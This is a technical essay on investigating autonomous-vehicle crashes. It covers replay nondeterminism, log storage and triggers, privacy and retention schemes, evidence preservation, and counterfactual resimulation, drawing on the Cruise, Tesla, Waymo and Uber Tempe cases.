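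Investigators will often replay the log on a different computer from the one in the car. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that repeated runs on one device usually match, but two generations of GPU may use different routines. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra changed the routines for a small image classifier on the same chip, its numerical outputs changed for all 1,000 test images, although none of the labels did. Converting the network to 8-bit integers made the outputs identical on every ARM processor they tested, because adding integers involves no rounding. They warn that some Intel-type processors cap intermediate sums, which can break the match.

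Whether such small differences matter depends on what the software does next. An object detector typically proposes many overlapping boxes, and a later step keeps the ones with the best scores. Li (2025), in *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning*, found that a CPU and a GPU ordered the candidate boxes differently and kept different ones, although their raw outputs agreed to within 0.00001. Sorting the candidates by a fixed rule solved the problem. A rounding difference could have worse consequences in a system like Uber's, where it might flip a near tie between "vehicle" and "other" and so discard the tracking history. Investigators can recognise a near tie only if the log includes the scores.

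Message timing can have larger effects than rounding. Driving software usually consists of several programs that send each other messages, and each program works with the latest message it has. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that issues a command every 20 milliseconds. In one run the detector takes slightly longer than usual, so at 40 milliseconds the planner uses the objects detected in the second camera image instead of the third. The planner may then issue a different command than it would in a run with the usual timing, even though the images and code are the same.

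In *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much the order of message processing varies between runs in ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software. In 20 runs of a benchmark modelled on the open-source driving system Autoware, they examined the order in which its planner processed messages from six sources. For 12 of the 15 pairs of sources, the share of cycles in which one source came first shifted by more than ten percentage points between runs. For three pairs, the usual order reversed completely.

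An experiment by Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026), in *RSLCPP*, comes closest to what an investigator would do. They replayed the same lidar recording 100 times on each of several processors, through software that estimates a vehicle's position. The position error was the same every time on one desktop processor but varied from run to run on two server processors. A small ARM processor couldn't keep up, so its estimate went badly wrong, and an investigator with only that machine might have blamed the algorithm.

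### What repeatable execution costs

Engineers can remove both sources of variation, at a price. Published costs for fixing the order of additions come mostly from language models and differ a lot:

- *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% of matrix-multiplication throughput.
- *LLM-42* (2026) measured a fixed-order routine that ran 63% slower than the standard one. When one request out of 11 needed repeatable results, all 11 had to use the slower routines, and the server's throughput fell by 56%.
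- The Chinese company DeepSeek says the overhead in its V4 model is minimal, according to Cankaya.

A carmaker may be able to avoid most of this burden. If the car's workload never changes shape, banning atomic additions and keeping a few of the onboard computers for replays is probably enough. Another option is to emulate the original hardware. Badash and colleagues exactly reproduced matrix multiplications from three generations of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor, and needed to know only which GPU had done the original work. A carmaker that designs its own chips would have to build its own emulator or give investigators the chips.

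Fixing the order of messages adds delay. Teper and colleagues ran the Autoware benchmark under a scheduler that always runs its parts in the same order, and the average delay from lidar scan to control signal was about 101 milliseconds in every run. Under ordinary ROS 2, the average ranged from 3 to 87 milliseconds across runs, once the system had settled after starting up. The worst delays were about the same under both, at 102 milliseconds. Much of the fixed delay comes from the way two timers line up in this benchmark, so another system might do better. But developers will be reluctant to accept a delay this long, because a car at 39 mph travels 1.7 metres in 100 milliseconds.

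Sagmeister and colleagues got identical results on every processor by running all the programs in a single thread, but they designed their method for simulation and testing, not for driving.

A less demanding option for accident investigation is for the developer to leave the car's scheduling unchanged and log which messages each computation read, which takes a few bytes per message. A replay tool can then impose the recorded order. The car's behaviour still varies from one drive to the next, but investigators can replay the drive that ended in the accident.

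Investigators also need to know whether a replay has succeeded. Cankaya suggests storing a hash of an intermediate result from late in the computation, since that result depends on almost everything before it. At ten frames a second, storing a 32-byte hash for each frame adds about 1.2 megabytes an hour. If the hashes match, the replay is exact up to that point. If they don't, investigators can find the first frame where the replay differs from the original, but they need the logged scores to see by how much.

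### How much data this produces

Camera images take up nearly all the space. Suppose that a car has ten cameras with 1920 × 1080 pixels, that each pixel takes 1.5 bytes (a 12-bit reading), and that the cameras run at ten frames a second:

1920 × 1080 × 1.5 × 10 × 10 ≈ 311 million bytes per second

That is 311 megabytes a second, or 1.1 terabytes an hour. A robotaxi that drives 15 hours a day would produce about 17 terabytes a day, before counting lidar and radar. A 20-second clip takes 6.2 gigabytes. Cameras running at 30 frames a second would triple all these figures.

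*Behavior Forests* (2024) estimates that Germany's roughly 60 million vehicles would produce 8.64 zettabytes a year if each drove for an hour a day. That is about 0.4 terabytes per car per hour.

The other items on the list need far less storage than images. *A Multi-model Approach for Video Data Retrieval in Autonomous Vehicle Development* (2024) describes test-drive logs from the driving-software company Zenseact, which contain thousands of signals. Thirty seconds of these signals contain roughly a million values, which take up about 8 megabytes at eight bytes each, while 30 seconds of raw images take up 9.3 gigabytes. A developer short of storage therefore has a good reason to reduce the image data but hardly any reason to leave out scores, commands or message order.

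The table compares four ways of recording. The figure for compressed video assumes 5 megabits a second for each camera.

| Method | Volume per car | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous raw recording | 1,100 GB an hour | Anything that happens after the disk is full, which takes 3.6 hours with a 4 TB disk |
| Raw clips saved by a trigger | 6.2 GB per 20 seconds | Near misses and violations that set off no trigger |
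| Compressed video | 23 GB an hour | Errors that depend on details the compression removed |
| Signals and object lists only | About 1 GB an hour | People and objects that the software never detected |

Compressed video is good evidence for a human viewer but a poor input for a replay, because the network in the car never received those exact pixels. If the replayed network misses a pedestrian, the compression might be the cause. An object list records exactly what the software detected, but engineers can't use it to test whether a new detector would have done better.

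### Choosing triggers

Triggered clips provide the most useful data for the storage they need, if the triggers are good. The car continuously overwrites a short buffer in memory and saves it when a trigger fires. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) uses 20-second clips from logs of everyday driving, each centred on the moment a driver took over from driver assistance. The centring is useful because the driver's hands or feet may start to move before the system registers the takeover.

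For crashes, a better split would be 15 seconds before the trigger and 5 seconds after. That would cover the UK's example of a driver who received at least 13 seconds of warnings. In the Tempe crash, it would have covered both the first detection and the operator's late braking.

Chapman notes that crash triggers work well for severe collisions but miss many minor ones, and that a very violent crash can damage the sensors or the recorder. A crash can also cut the power before the car has saved the buffer. Saving a 6.2-gigabyte buffer at one gigabyte a second takes more than six seconds, so the recorder needs a backup battery or must write continuously to permanent storage.

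Recorders can still overwrite saved clips. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's rule for event data recorders, requires memory for at least three events. The recorder locks an event if, for example, an airbag fires. A bump that slows the car by 10 km/h without setting off any restraint would trigger a recording, but later bumps could overwrite it.

Developers can add triggers for events that fall short of a crash. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders and Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) lists a proposal from the European Commission, Germany and TRL on how long event recorders should record when automatic emergency braking triggers them. Such a trigger would catch near misses in which the car braked, but not those in which it failed to notice the danger. Tesla's "shadow mode", as *Behavior Forests* describes it, saves data when the driver's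 path differs from the one the software predicted, so this trigger wouldn't work in a driverless car.

Chapman's list of early warning signs suggests other triggers, including uncertain object labels, breaches of traffic rules and complaints from passengers or other road users. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin hit nothing, and a trigger for traffic violations might have failed because a remote agent had told the car that the bus's signals were not active. A trigger on every query to a remote agent would have worked. The clip would have to run until the car finished the manoeuvre, since a 20-second clip might end before the car reached the bus.

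### Privacy

A car that records its surroundings also records people who never agreed to it. The images show their faces, who they were with, and when and where they were there. A robotaxi's location log can reveal where a passenger lives, worships or sees a doctor. Once a company has stored this data, thieves can steal it, police can ask for it, and the company may find new uses for it. Keeping data longer increases these risks because more of it accumulates.

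The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect personal data for a stated purpose, to collect only what that purpose requires, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Investigating accidents is a legitimate purpose, but it seems unlikely to justify keeping years of footage from uneventful trips.

The UN rule for event data recorders, which the EU has adopted, goes furthest by excluding audio, video, the vehicle's identity and location, and the time of the event. This makes the device nearly useless for tracking anyone, and investigators can manage without the excluded data as long as they take the recorder out of the wrecked car themselves. A file on a company's server has no such physical link to the car, so investigators need the identity and time to know that they have the right record.

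Investigators have a strong case for keeping more data, because they can't know in advance which data will matter. In Tempe, the most damaging evidence against the operator came from a camera pointed at her face and from a streaming service's records. The streaming records were useful only because investigators knew exactly when the trip took place. A recorder designed to protect the operator's privacy might have kept neither the video nor the time of the trip.

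Blurring faces before storage helps protect privacy, but a replay would then give the network images that it never received on the road. With the originals gone, nobody could measure how much difference this made. Blurring could also remove evidence, such as whether a pedestrian was looking towards the car. It would be better to encrypt the originals, keep them briefly, and give engineers blurred copies for everyday work. Removing the location would also interfere with replay, since the software needs the car's position on its map to reproduce its decisions, and the images would still show the street.

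Access controls can reduce the conflict between privacy and investigation. A company could split the decryption key for raw footage with an independent body, so that neither could open a file alone, and log every use. This would slow down engineers with good reasons to look, and someone would have to set up and fund the independent body. But a company can give up much of its broad access to long recordings of ordinary driving, which causes most of the harm to privacy, without losing much that is useful to investigators, because most of the value to them comes from short recordings of unusual events.

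### A tiered retention scheme

The example scheme below is for a robotaxi that drives 15 hours a day, and its retention periods are not legal requirements. It assumes the robotaxi saves ten triggered clips a day and one clip at a random moment each hour.

| Tier | Contents | Kept for | Volume per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Every deployed model, program and configuration, and each car's calibration | As long as anyone can bring a claim | Small; mostly shared by the whole fleet |
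| Signals | Objects with scores, message order, commands, actuator response, remote messages, hashes | 90 days | 14 GB |
| Video | Compressed, from all ten cameras | 7 days | 340 GB |
| Triggered clips | 20 seconds of raw data and a state snapshot | 30 days | 62 GB |
| Random clips | The same, regardless of triggers | 30 days | 93 GB |
| Hold | Everything relevant to a crash, complaint or official request | Until inquiries and lawsuits end | Varies |

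The car would store about 510 gigabytes a day, 3% of what continuous raw recording would produce. With every tier full, the company would have about 8.3 terabytes per car, excluding the archive and any holds. That equals half a day's worth of raw data.

The software archive should come first in any budget. It costs little and contains no footage of bystanders. Without it, nobody can rerun the software that produced the decision, so the raw clips are much less useful.

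The random clips are meant to find errors that no trigger catches, such as a classifier labeling a person as a vehicle with high confidence. They cover only about 0.6% of driving time, so they would almost certainly miss any particular incident. But a fleet of 3,000 cars would record 45,000 clips a day, and reviewers could estimate how common an error is from a small sample.

If an incident sets off no trigger, the company keeps only compressed video and signals, and it deletes the video after a week. Together they are enough to establish what happened, and perhaps to rerun the planner from the logged objects, but not to reproduce what the detector did. If a school district took ten days to review its bus cameras and report a violation, the car's video would already be gone. Keeping video for 30 days would prevent this in most cases, but the company would then hold about 10 terabytes of street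 footage per car instead of 2.4, nearly all of it showing people who have nothing to do with any incident.

Short retention also protects the company, because deleting video on the eighth day under its normal schedule destroys the evidence without breaking its own rules. A regulator could limit this by approving retention periods in advance and requiring the company to suspend deletion automatically after a crash or complaint. If the car doesn't recognise an incident, somebody outside the company still has to ask for the video within the week.

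## Securing the evidence after an accident

After an accident, investigators need to secure the data before the company deletes it under its retention schedule. The car may still be powered, connected and recording over its own memory. The company can usually access it remotely, but a police officer at the scene cannot read any of its data. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair because nobody can collect overwritten data again.

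### The order of work

1. **Stop overwriting and remote updates.** The company suspends deletion in the car and on its servers, and blocks new software from reaching the car. Simply cutting the power is risky because it can erase anything held only in working memory, so the car should save its buffer first.
2. **Copy the on-board storage.** Investigators copy every bit, through a device that prevents writing to the original, and then work only on the copy. An export made with the company's own software contains only what that software selects. A full copy also picks up remnants of deleted files.
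3. **Demand cloud and fleet logs.** The demand should cover everything the car uploaded, the record of when it did so, and similar events elsewhere in the fleet. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency told Waymo that it would look for other incidents like the one that had prompted its school bus inquiry.
4. **Freeze the software build and model.** The company sets aside the exact program, parameters, configuration and map that were in use. The next release may replace them on every car in the fleet.
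5. **Collect remote-operator records.** These include the messages in both directions, the images on the agent's screen and the delay in transmitting them. After the Santa Monica collision, according to the NTSB, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. Anyone who took its position there as evidence of where it had stopped after the impact would have been wrong.
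6. **Take hashes.** Investigators compute them as they make each copy and lodge them with someone outside the company. A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since then, but not that it was complete or genuine beforehand.
7. **Record custody.** A log lists everyone who held each item, when they held it and what they did to it.
8. **Find independent sources.** Street cameras, phones, other vehicles and witnesses can all expose gaps in the company's data. This search has to start on the first day, alongside everything else, because shops and bus operators overwrite their recordings too.

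### Cruise in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The fullest account is in a regulatory filing by Cruise (2024), which contains two reports the company commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car's data.

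| Seconds from the car's first contact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her for the last time |
| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph; the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second |
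| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Exponent traced the dragging to the way the software located the impact. When the car sensed a collision, it looked up where its tracking system had last placed nearby objects. The pedestrian was lying on the road, and the lidar sensors used for this detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but after a side impact it tried to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a wrongly labelled lane edge in its map kept it from accepting its position as a place to stop.

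The system's changing classification of the pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because the collision software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. An investigator who expected the same failure as in the Tempe crash could easily have blamed the classification by mistake. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

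A camera on the left of the Cruise car showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout the dragging. A series of choices determined whether anyone outside the company would see that footage. Police let Cruise take the car away instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. A 45-second video from nine cameras was ready by 2:14 the next morning. By the time Cruise met regulators that day, more than 100 of its employees had been told that the car had moved with the woman underneath.

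At the meeting with NHTSA, an employee played the longer video over a faulty connection. At least two people who were there said the employee paused it after the first impact and never resumed. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. NHTSA received the full file a few hours later, but Cruise's first two written reports also left out the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the video it saw ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise staff present said they had played the whole video, and a forensic examination of the presenter's computer couldn't determine which account was correct. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

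An official who watches a shared screen has no file to examine afterwards. The DMV's later request was much better. It asked for all nine camera views, from 60 seconds before contact until police told the remote assistant to disable the car, so the company couldn't choose where the recording ended.

Cruise was also slow to question the remote assistance workers who had been watching. An employee interviewed members of the team more than a week after the crash. According to the notes, one had been able to "see and hear the bumps" and another had seen the car already pulling over. By the time Quinn Emanuel learned of the two, Cruise had made large job cuts. One declined an interview and the other didn't reply.

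Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, none of them regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. In November 2024 Cruise nevertheless accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and prosecutors deferred the case (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian*, 2024), and California's utilities commission fined it $112,500 (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*).

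The technical findings are more credible than the finding about intent, because they embarrass the company that paid for them. But they still rest on data that Cruise supplied and Exponent viewed with Cruise's software, and Exponent says it can't guarantee that the data was accurate or complete. Outside scholars are even further from the original data. Koopman (2024) analysed the crash mainly from the same two reports, and in the public version of Exponent's report, the detailed account of what the software perceived just before and after the impact is almost entirely blacked out.

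### Benavides v. Tesla

Cruise never denied having the recording, but in a lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, Tesla told the plaintiffs that crash data they wanted did not exist.

George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in a Model S when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it. An independent researcher later recovered data that had been missing. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, reported that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

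Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent a snapshot of the collision to Tesla's servers and marked its own copy for deletion. Deleting a file usually removes only its index entry, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. A researcher working for the plaintiffs found traces of the snapshot in a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory, and the data then turned up on Tesla's servers too. At trial, the plaintiffs used it to argue that the software had detected the SUV and a person in the car's path but had not warned McGee.

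The case shows why investigators should take a complete copy of the storage early, even if the company says there is nothing on it, and why they should ask for upload records. A record that the car sent a file and a server acknowledged it is evidence that the company once had the file, even if the company can't find it now.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and that Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief in July urging the court to throw out the award, lists the case as pending. The verdict doesn't show how much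 weight the jurors gave the recovered data.

Few plaintiffs reach trial. Fortune (2025) reports that judges had dismissed many similar cases against Tesla, or the company had settled them. If Tesla had accepted a $60 million offer to settle this case, the public might have learned much less about the data. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, too late to help other people using the same version of the software.

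### Waymo in Austin

In the Austin school bus incident, a genuine log could have misled investigators. The car's event log would show that it stopped, sent a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals, received the answer "No" and drove on. Judged by that log alone, the car behaved as its designers would want and had no reason to stop. Footage from the bus's external cameras contradicted the answer.

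The car's own images may also show the stop arms, if the car saved them. But someone would have to think to check the log against those images, even though the log records the answer as settled.

To explain the wrong answer, investigators need records from the remote assistance centre. These should show what the agent saw, from which cameras, how sharp and how old the images were, and whether the agent could see the side of the bus with the stop arms. They should also show how long the agent had to decide and how many other cars the agent was handling. Investigators also need the exact wording of the query, because a "No" could mean that the agent saw no school bus, or saw one and thought its signals were off.

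Companies disclose little of this voluntarily. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey into Waymo and six other operators. All seven refused to say how often remote staff intervene. The delay between car and agent varied widely, and each company set its own limit for what was safe. There is no common standard from which to infer the delay, so investigators have to obtain the measured delay for the call in question.

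The timeline also allows more than one explanation of why the car made the query. Shepardson (2026) writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that other vehicles passing the bus prompted it. In its preliminary account, the NTSB mentions three passing cars before it mentions the query, but doesn't say that they caused it.

#### Testing Waymo's diagnosis

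Waymo explained its earlier violations in its December 2025 recall report to NHTSA. Its cars were designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, when a car was waiting for a bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

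The violations continued after every car had the fix, which suggests that this does not explain all of them. The Austin school district reported another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*, and the incident with the remote agent followed in January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports one more on 25 March. NHTSA opened its new inquiry because it found that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November.

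That finding is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds. The faulty release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 24 school weeks followed between the fix and the start of June. If NHTSA counted incidents up to June and the fix cut the weekly rate by 60%, there would still be slightly more incidents after the fix than before it, since 24 × 0.4 = 9.6 weeks' worth at the old rate, against nine before. A growing fleet would increase the later count further. NHTSA has withheld the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't work out the rates.

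Bot Mutiny also reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. This is not very informative either, because by Waymo's account the first known case of the fault produced no citation. The company found it through its own monitoring.

A better test would sort the incidents by mechanism. For each one, investigators would check which software version the car was running, whether the system had classified the car as blocking the bus, and whether a remote agent had told it to proceed. The version matters especially in November, when only some cars had the fix. If a car with the fix moved off because the system classified it as blocking the bus, that would be evidence against the fix. The January case seems to have been caused by a wrong answer from a human. Waymo could still be right about the earlier violations, but its diagnosis doesn't fully explain why its cars pass school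 buses.

Even a clean record after November would not have fully confirmed the diagnosis, because the same release included other changes to how the cars behave around stopped school buses, and one of those might have produced the clean record instead.

### Who should hold the data

Companies have real reasons to keep control of their logs:

- **Trade secrets.** Detailed logs reveal how a system is built, and a competitor could learn from them.
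- **Privacy.** The recordings show injured people and bystanders. At the Cruise crash, a contractor who took more than 100 photos and videos was told to bring the phone in rather than post the video on the usual internal channel. The contractor thought this was to protect the victim.
- **Proprietary tools.** Raw data may be unreadable without the company's software and engineers. Exponent needed frequent help from Cruise's engineers to follow how the car made its decisions.

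The first two are reasons to restrict who sees the data, and courts and safety agencies can do that without leaving the only copy with the company. The third is a reason to have the company's engineers in the room. Outsiders can misread unfamiliar formats, and the quick access recorder from the Qantas flight would have misled anyone who relied on it alone. But if the company holds the data, chooses the excerpt and supplies the only tool for reading it, an error or a lie can be almost impossible to detect.

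As a workable compromise, an independent examiner would copy and hash everything before the company begins its own analysis. The company would then supply and explain the decoding software, and the examiner would run it on the sealed copy. Company engineers could challenge the examiner's interpretation but not withdraw the data. Published reports could leave out design details and faces, provided the investigators had seen them.

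The NTSB can get fairly close to this through its party system. An injured person has to ask a court for a similar arrangement, usually after the company has had sole access to the data for months. The police are often the only outsiders present in the first hour, so it would help if they had a standing rule that nobody moves a driverless car to a company garage until someone independent has a copy of its storage or has at least sealed it.

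## Replaying the log and testing what would have changed the outcome

Once investigators have a verified copy of the log and the software, they can run a counterfactual test, which replays the last few seconds with something changed. It might show whether a car would have stopped if its software had kept an object's tracking history. The result is only as reliable as the replay is accurate, so investigators first have to check that an unchanged replay matches the real event.

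### The procedure

1. **Reproduce the logged outputs.** Investigators feed the recorded inputs to the unaltered software and compare its outputs with the log. For the Tempe crash, the replay would have to give Elaine Herzberg the same labels and predicted paths at the same times.
2. **Measure the mismatch.** Timing and rounding often prevent an exact match. Suppose that replays of the original software start braking up to 0.2 seconds before or after the logged time. If a change to the software then shifts the braking by 0.1 seconds, the shift could be noise.
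3. **Change one thing.** Everything else stays as recorded. If the change means editing sensor data, such as removing the bicycle, investigators also need a control edit that shouldn't matter, such as removing a road sign. If the label changes in both cases, the software may be reacting to the editing.
4. **Rerun many times.** The runs should vary whatever the investigators don't know exactly, such as the pedestrian's speed, the grip of the road or the order of messages.
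5. **Report the spread.** A result such as 83 stops in 100 runs, with impacts at 5 to 12 mph in the rest, is much more useful than a statement that the car would have stopped.

Investigators sometimes have to adjust an unknown quantity to make the replay match the log. After the Qantas dive, Airbus varied the length of a data spike until the simulated elevator movements agreed with the recorded ones. This is legitimate, but the value has to stay fixed once the counterfactual tests begin. Otherwise investigators could keep adjusting it until they got the result they wanted.

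### When the recording is enough

The simplest kind of rerun is open-loop replay, which feeds the software the recorded inputs regardless of what it decides. It can show what a changed version would have perceived, predicted or decided, up to the moment when that version would have moved the car differently. In Tempe, investigators could have used it to find when the software would first have predicted a collision if it had kept Herzberg's earlier positions.

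After that moment, the recording shows the road from the wrong place. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² falls behind its recorded position by ½ × 3 × t² metres, which is 0.4 metres after half a second, 1.5 metres after one second and 6 metres after two. Open-loop replay can also make a bad controller look better than it is. If the controller steers slightly too far left in every frame, the next recorded frame still shows the car in the middle of its lane, so the errors never accumulate.

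To find out whether the car would have hit anyone, investigators usually need closed-loop resimulation, in which the system's new actions change what happens next. They then have to decide how everyone else on the road would have reacted.

For about the first second of a rerun, investigators can reuse the recorded movements of other road users, because other drivers need roughly that long to notice a change and respond. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) rely on this argument in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* and warn that it fails over longer periods. For example, a pedestrian who would have stopped when the car slowed keeps walking in the rerun, because the rerun repeats the recorded movements.

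The NTSB noted that in the Tempe crash, Herzberg looked over her right shoulder towards the car about a second before it hit her. If the car had braked earlier, she might have stopped, hurried or carried on as before. Investigators could use a model of typical pedestrians to guess which, but nobody knows whether she would have behaved typically. They would do better to simulate all three and report whether the conclusion holds in each.

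### Generating views the car never recorded

A camera six metres further back would have recorded a different image, which the simulator has to create. It can do this by reconstructing the scene in three dimensions and rendering it from the new position. Gaussian splatting, for example, represents a scene as a huge number of soft coloured blobs, which a program adjusts until the rendered images match the recorded ones. Lidar data is easier to adapt to a new position because it already consists of points in space. Neither method can recover what was behind a parked van if no sensor detected it.

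Engineers can also use a driving world model, a network trained on driving video that generates the next few seconds from the preceding footage and a chosen path for the car. Waymo has demonstrated one by simulating a recorded drive along a different route, according to Zhang and colleagues. They argue that such models, as people normally use them, answer a different question from the investigator's:

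Usual prediction: p(Y | H, a′)

Counterfactual: p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺)

Here H is the footage up to the moment of the change, a′ is the car's alternative action, and Y is the video that would follow. F⁺ is what the car recorded after that moment, which the usual method ignores. Suppose an investigator gives a world model the footage from just before the child ran into the road in Santa Monica and uses it to simulate the car driving more slowly. Nothing in the input requires the model to generate a child, so it might well show an empty street, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that driving more slowly would have prevented the collision.

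A proper counterfactual first uses F⁺ to infer what the world was like on that occasion, then changes the car's action, and then predicts the result. To measure how much this matters, the researchers needed to know what really would have happened, which no road recording can tell them. They therefore used CARLA, a driving simulator, and ran each of 186 short scenes three times:

- with the car's original action;
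- with an alternative action, such as braking;
- with the alternative action but without the main event, such as another car pulling out of a side street.

The researchers gave two publicly available world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, the history of each scene and had them generate the next second under the alternative action. A score of 0 meant that the video matched the run without the event, and 1 meant that it matched the true counterfactual. Vista scored 0.38 and DrivingWorld 0.31, so both were closer to the run without the event. The researchers then moved pixels from the real continuation into the new viewpoint and had the models fill in the gaps. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

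The score mostly reflects whether the right kind of event appears, and is weak evidence that the details are right. When the researchers supplied pixels from a different scene with a similar event, the models still scored 0.62 and 0.64. A separate measure of visual difference did detect the wrong scenes. The main results include no pedestrians, because the researchers had only ten cases involving them.

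The study compared images but did not run driving software on them. A generated image can look right to a person and still change a detector's output. Before relying on a simulator, investigators should use it to generate the view from the car's original position and check that the software responds as it did in the log.

### Volvo's simulation and Uber's rerun

The NTSB obtained two counterfactual tests of the Tempe crash from the companies involved. Volvo simulated what its factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking would have done if Uber had left them on. Its engineers used the car's known position and speed and created 20 versions of Herzberg's movement, varying her walking speed and crossing angle. In each version, she walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

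According to the NTSB, the simulated system detected the danger at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. When the driver did not respond, the car still avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which leaves out one of the hardest parts of the problem, recognising someone pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB also gives 43 mph as the highest speed at which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, and the car was travelling slightly faster than this limit 1.4 seconds before impact. The result of 17 out of 20 does not mean an 85% chance of avoiding the crash, because Volvo chose the versions to cover a range of movements and did not weight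 them by how likely they were.

Tests with real sensors partly support the simulation. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 of the same model year, at the same speed, towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle on a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The European safety programme Euro NCAP tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, which avoided an adult dummy crossing its path at speeds up to 37 mph. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that Volvo's system would have made the crash less severe, but weaker evidence that it would have prevented it.

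Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The company told the NTSB that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. The software began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, and Uber concluded that this would have prevented the crash.

Besides changing how the system handled tracking history and pedestrians' crossing goals, Uber had by then removed the one-second pause before emergency braking, allowed the car to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and raised the limit on jerk from 5 to 20 m/s³. The new version also contained changes that the NTSB's reports do not list. The rerun is therefore good evidence that the new system was better, but it does not show which defect in the old one mattered.

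A quick calculation narrows this down a little. Four seconds before impact the car was about 76 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s, so to stop in time it needed a deceleration of only

20² / (2 × 76) ≈ 2.6 m/s²

This is far below the 7 m/s² at which Uber's software classified a situation as an emergency, so the new emergency rules were probably irrelevant and the improvement came from an earlier stage (detection, classification or prediction). Keeping the tracking history would not by itself explain why the new version labelled Herzberg correctly, so Uber must have changed something in perception too.

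Investigators could have learned more by testing one change at a time in the software from the crash. They could have changed only how it treated tracking history, then restored the original treatment and changed only how it handled the crossing goal.

### A braking calculation for Tempe

The effect of the emergency rules is simple enough to estimate by hand. Uber's system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.31 m/s. Adding up the logged speeds over the remaining time puts it about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. After braking at a constant deceleration a over a distance d, a car that started at speed u has a speed v given by

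v² = u² − 2ad

If the car had braked from the start at 7 m/s², Uber's limit on deceleration, it would have reached Herzberg at 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph (v² = 19.31² − 2 × 7 × 22.3 ≈ 61).

If the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ also applies, the deceleration rises from zero to 5t m/s² after t seconds. The car's speed is then 19.31 − 2.5t² m/s, and it has covered 19.31t − (5/6)t³ metres. It reaches Herzberg after 1.23 seconds, at 15.5 m/s, or about 35 mph.

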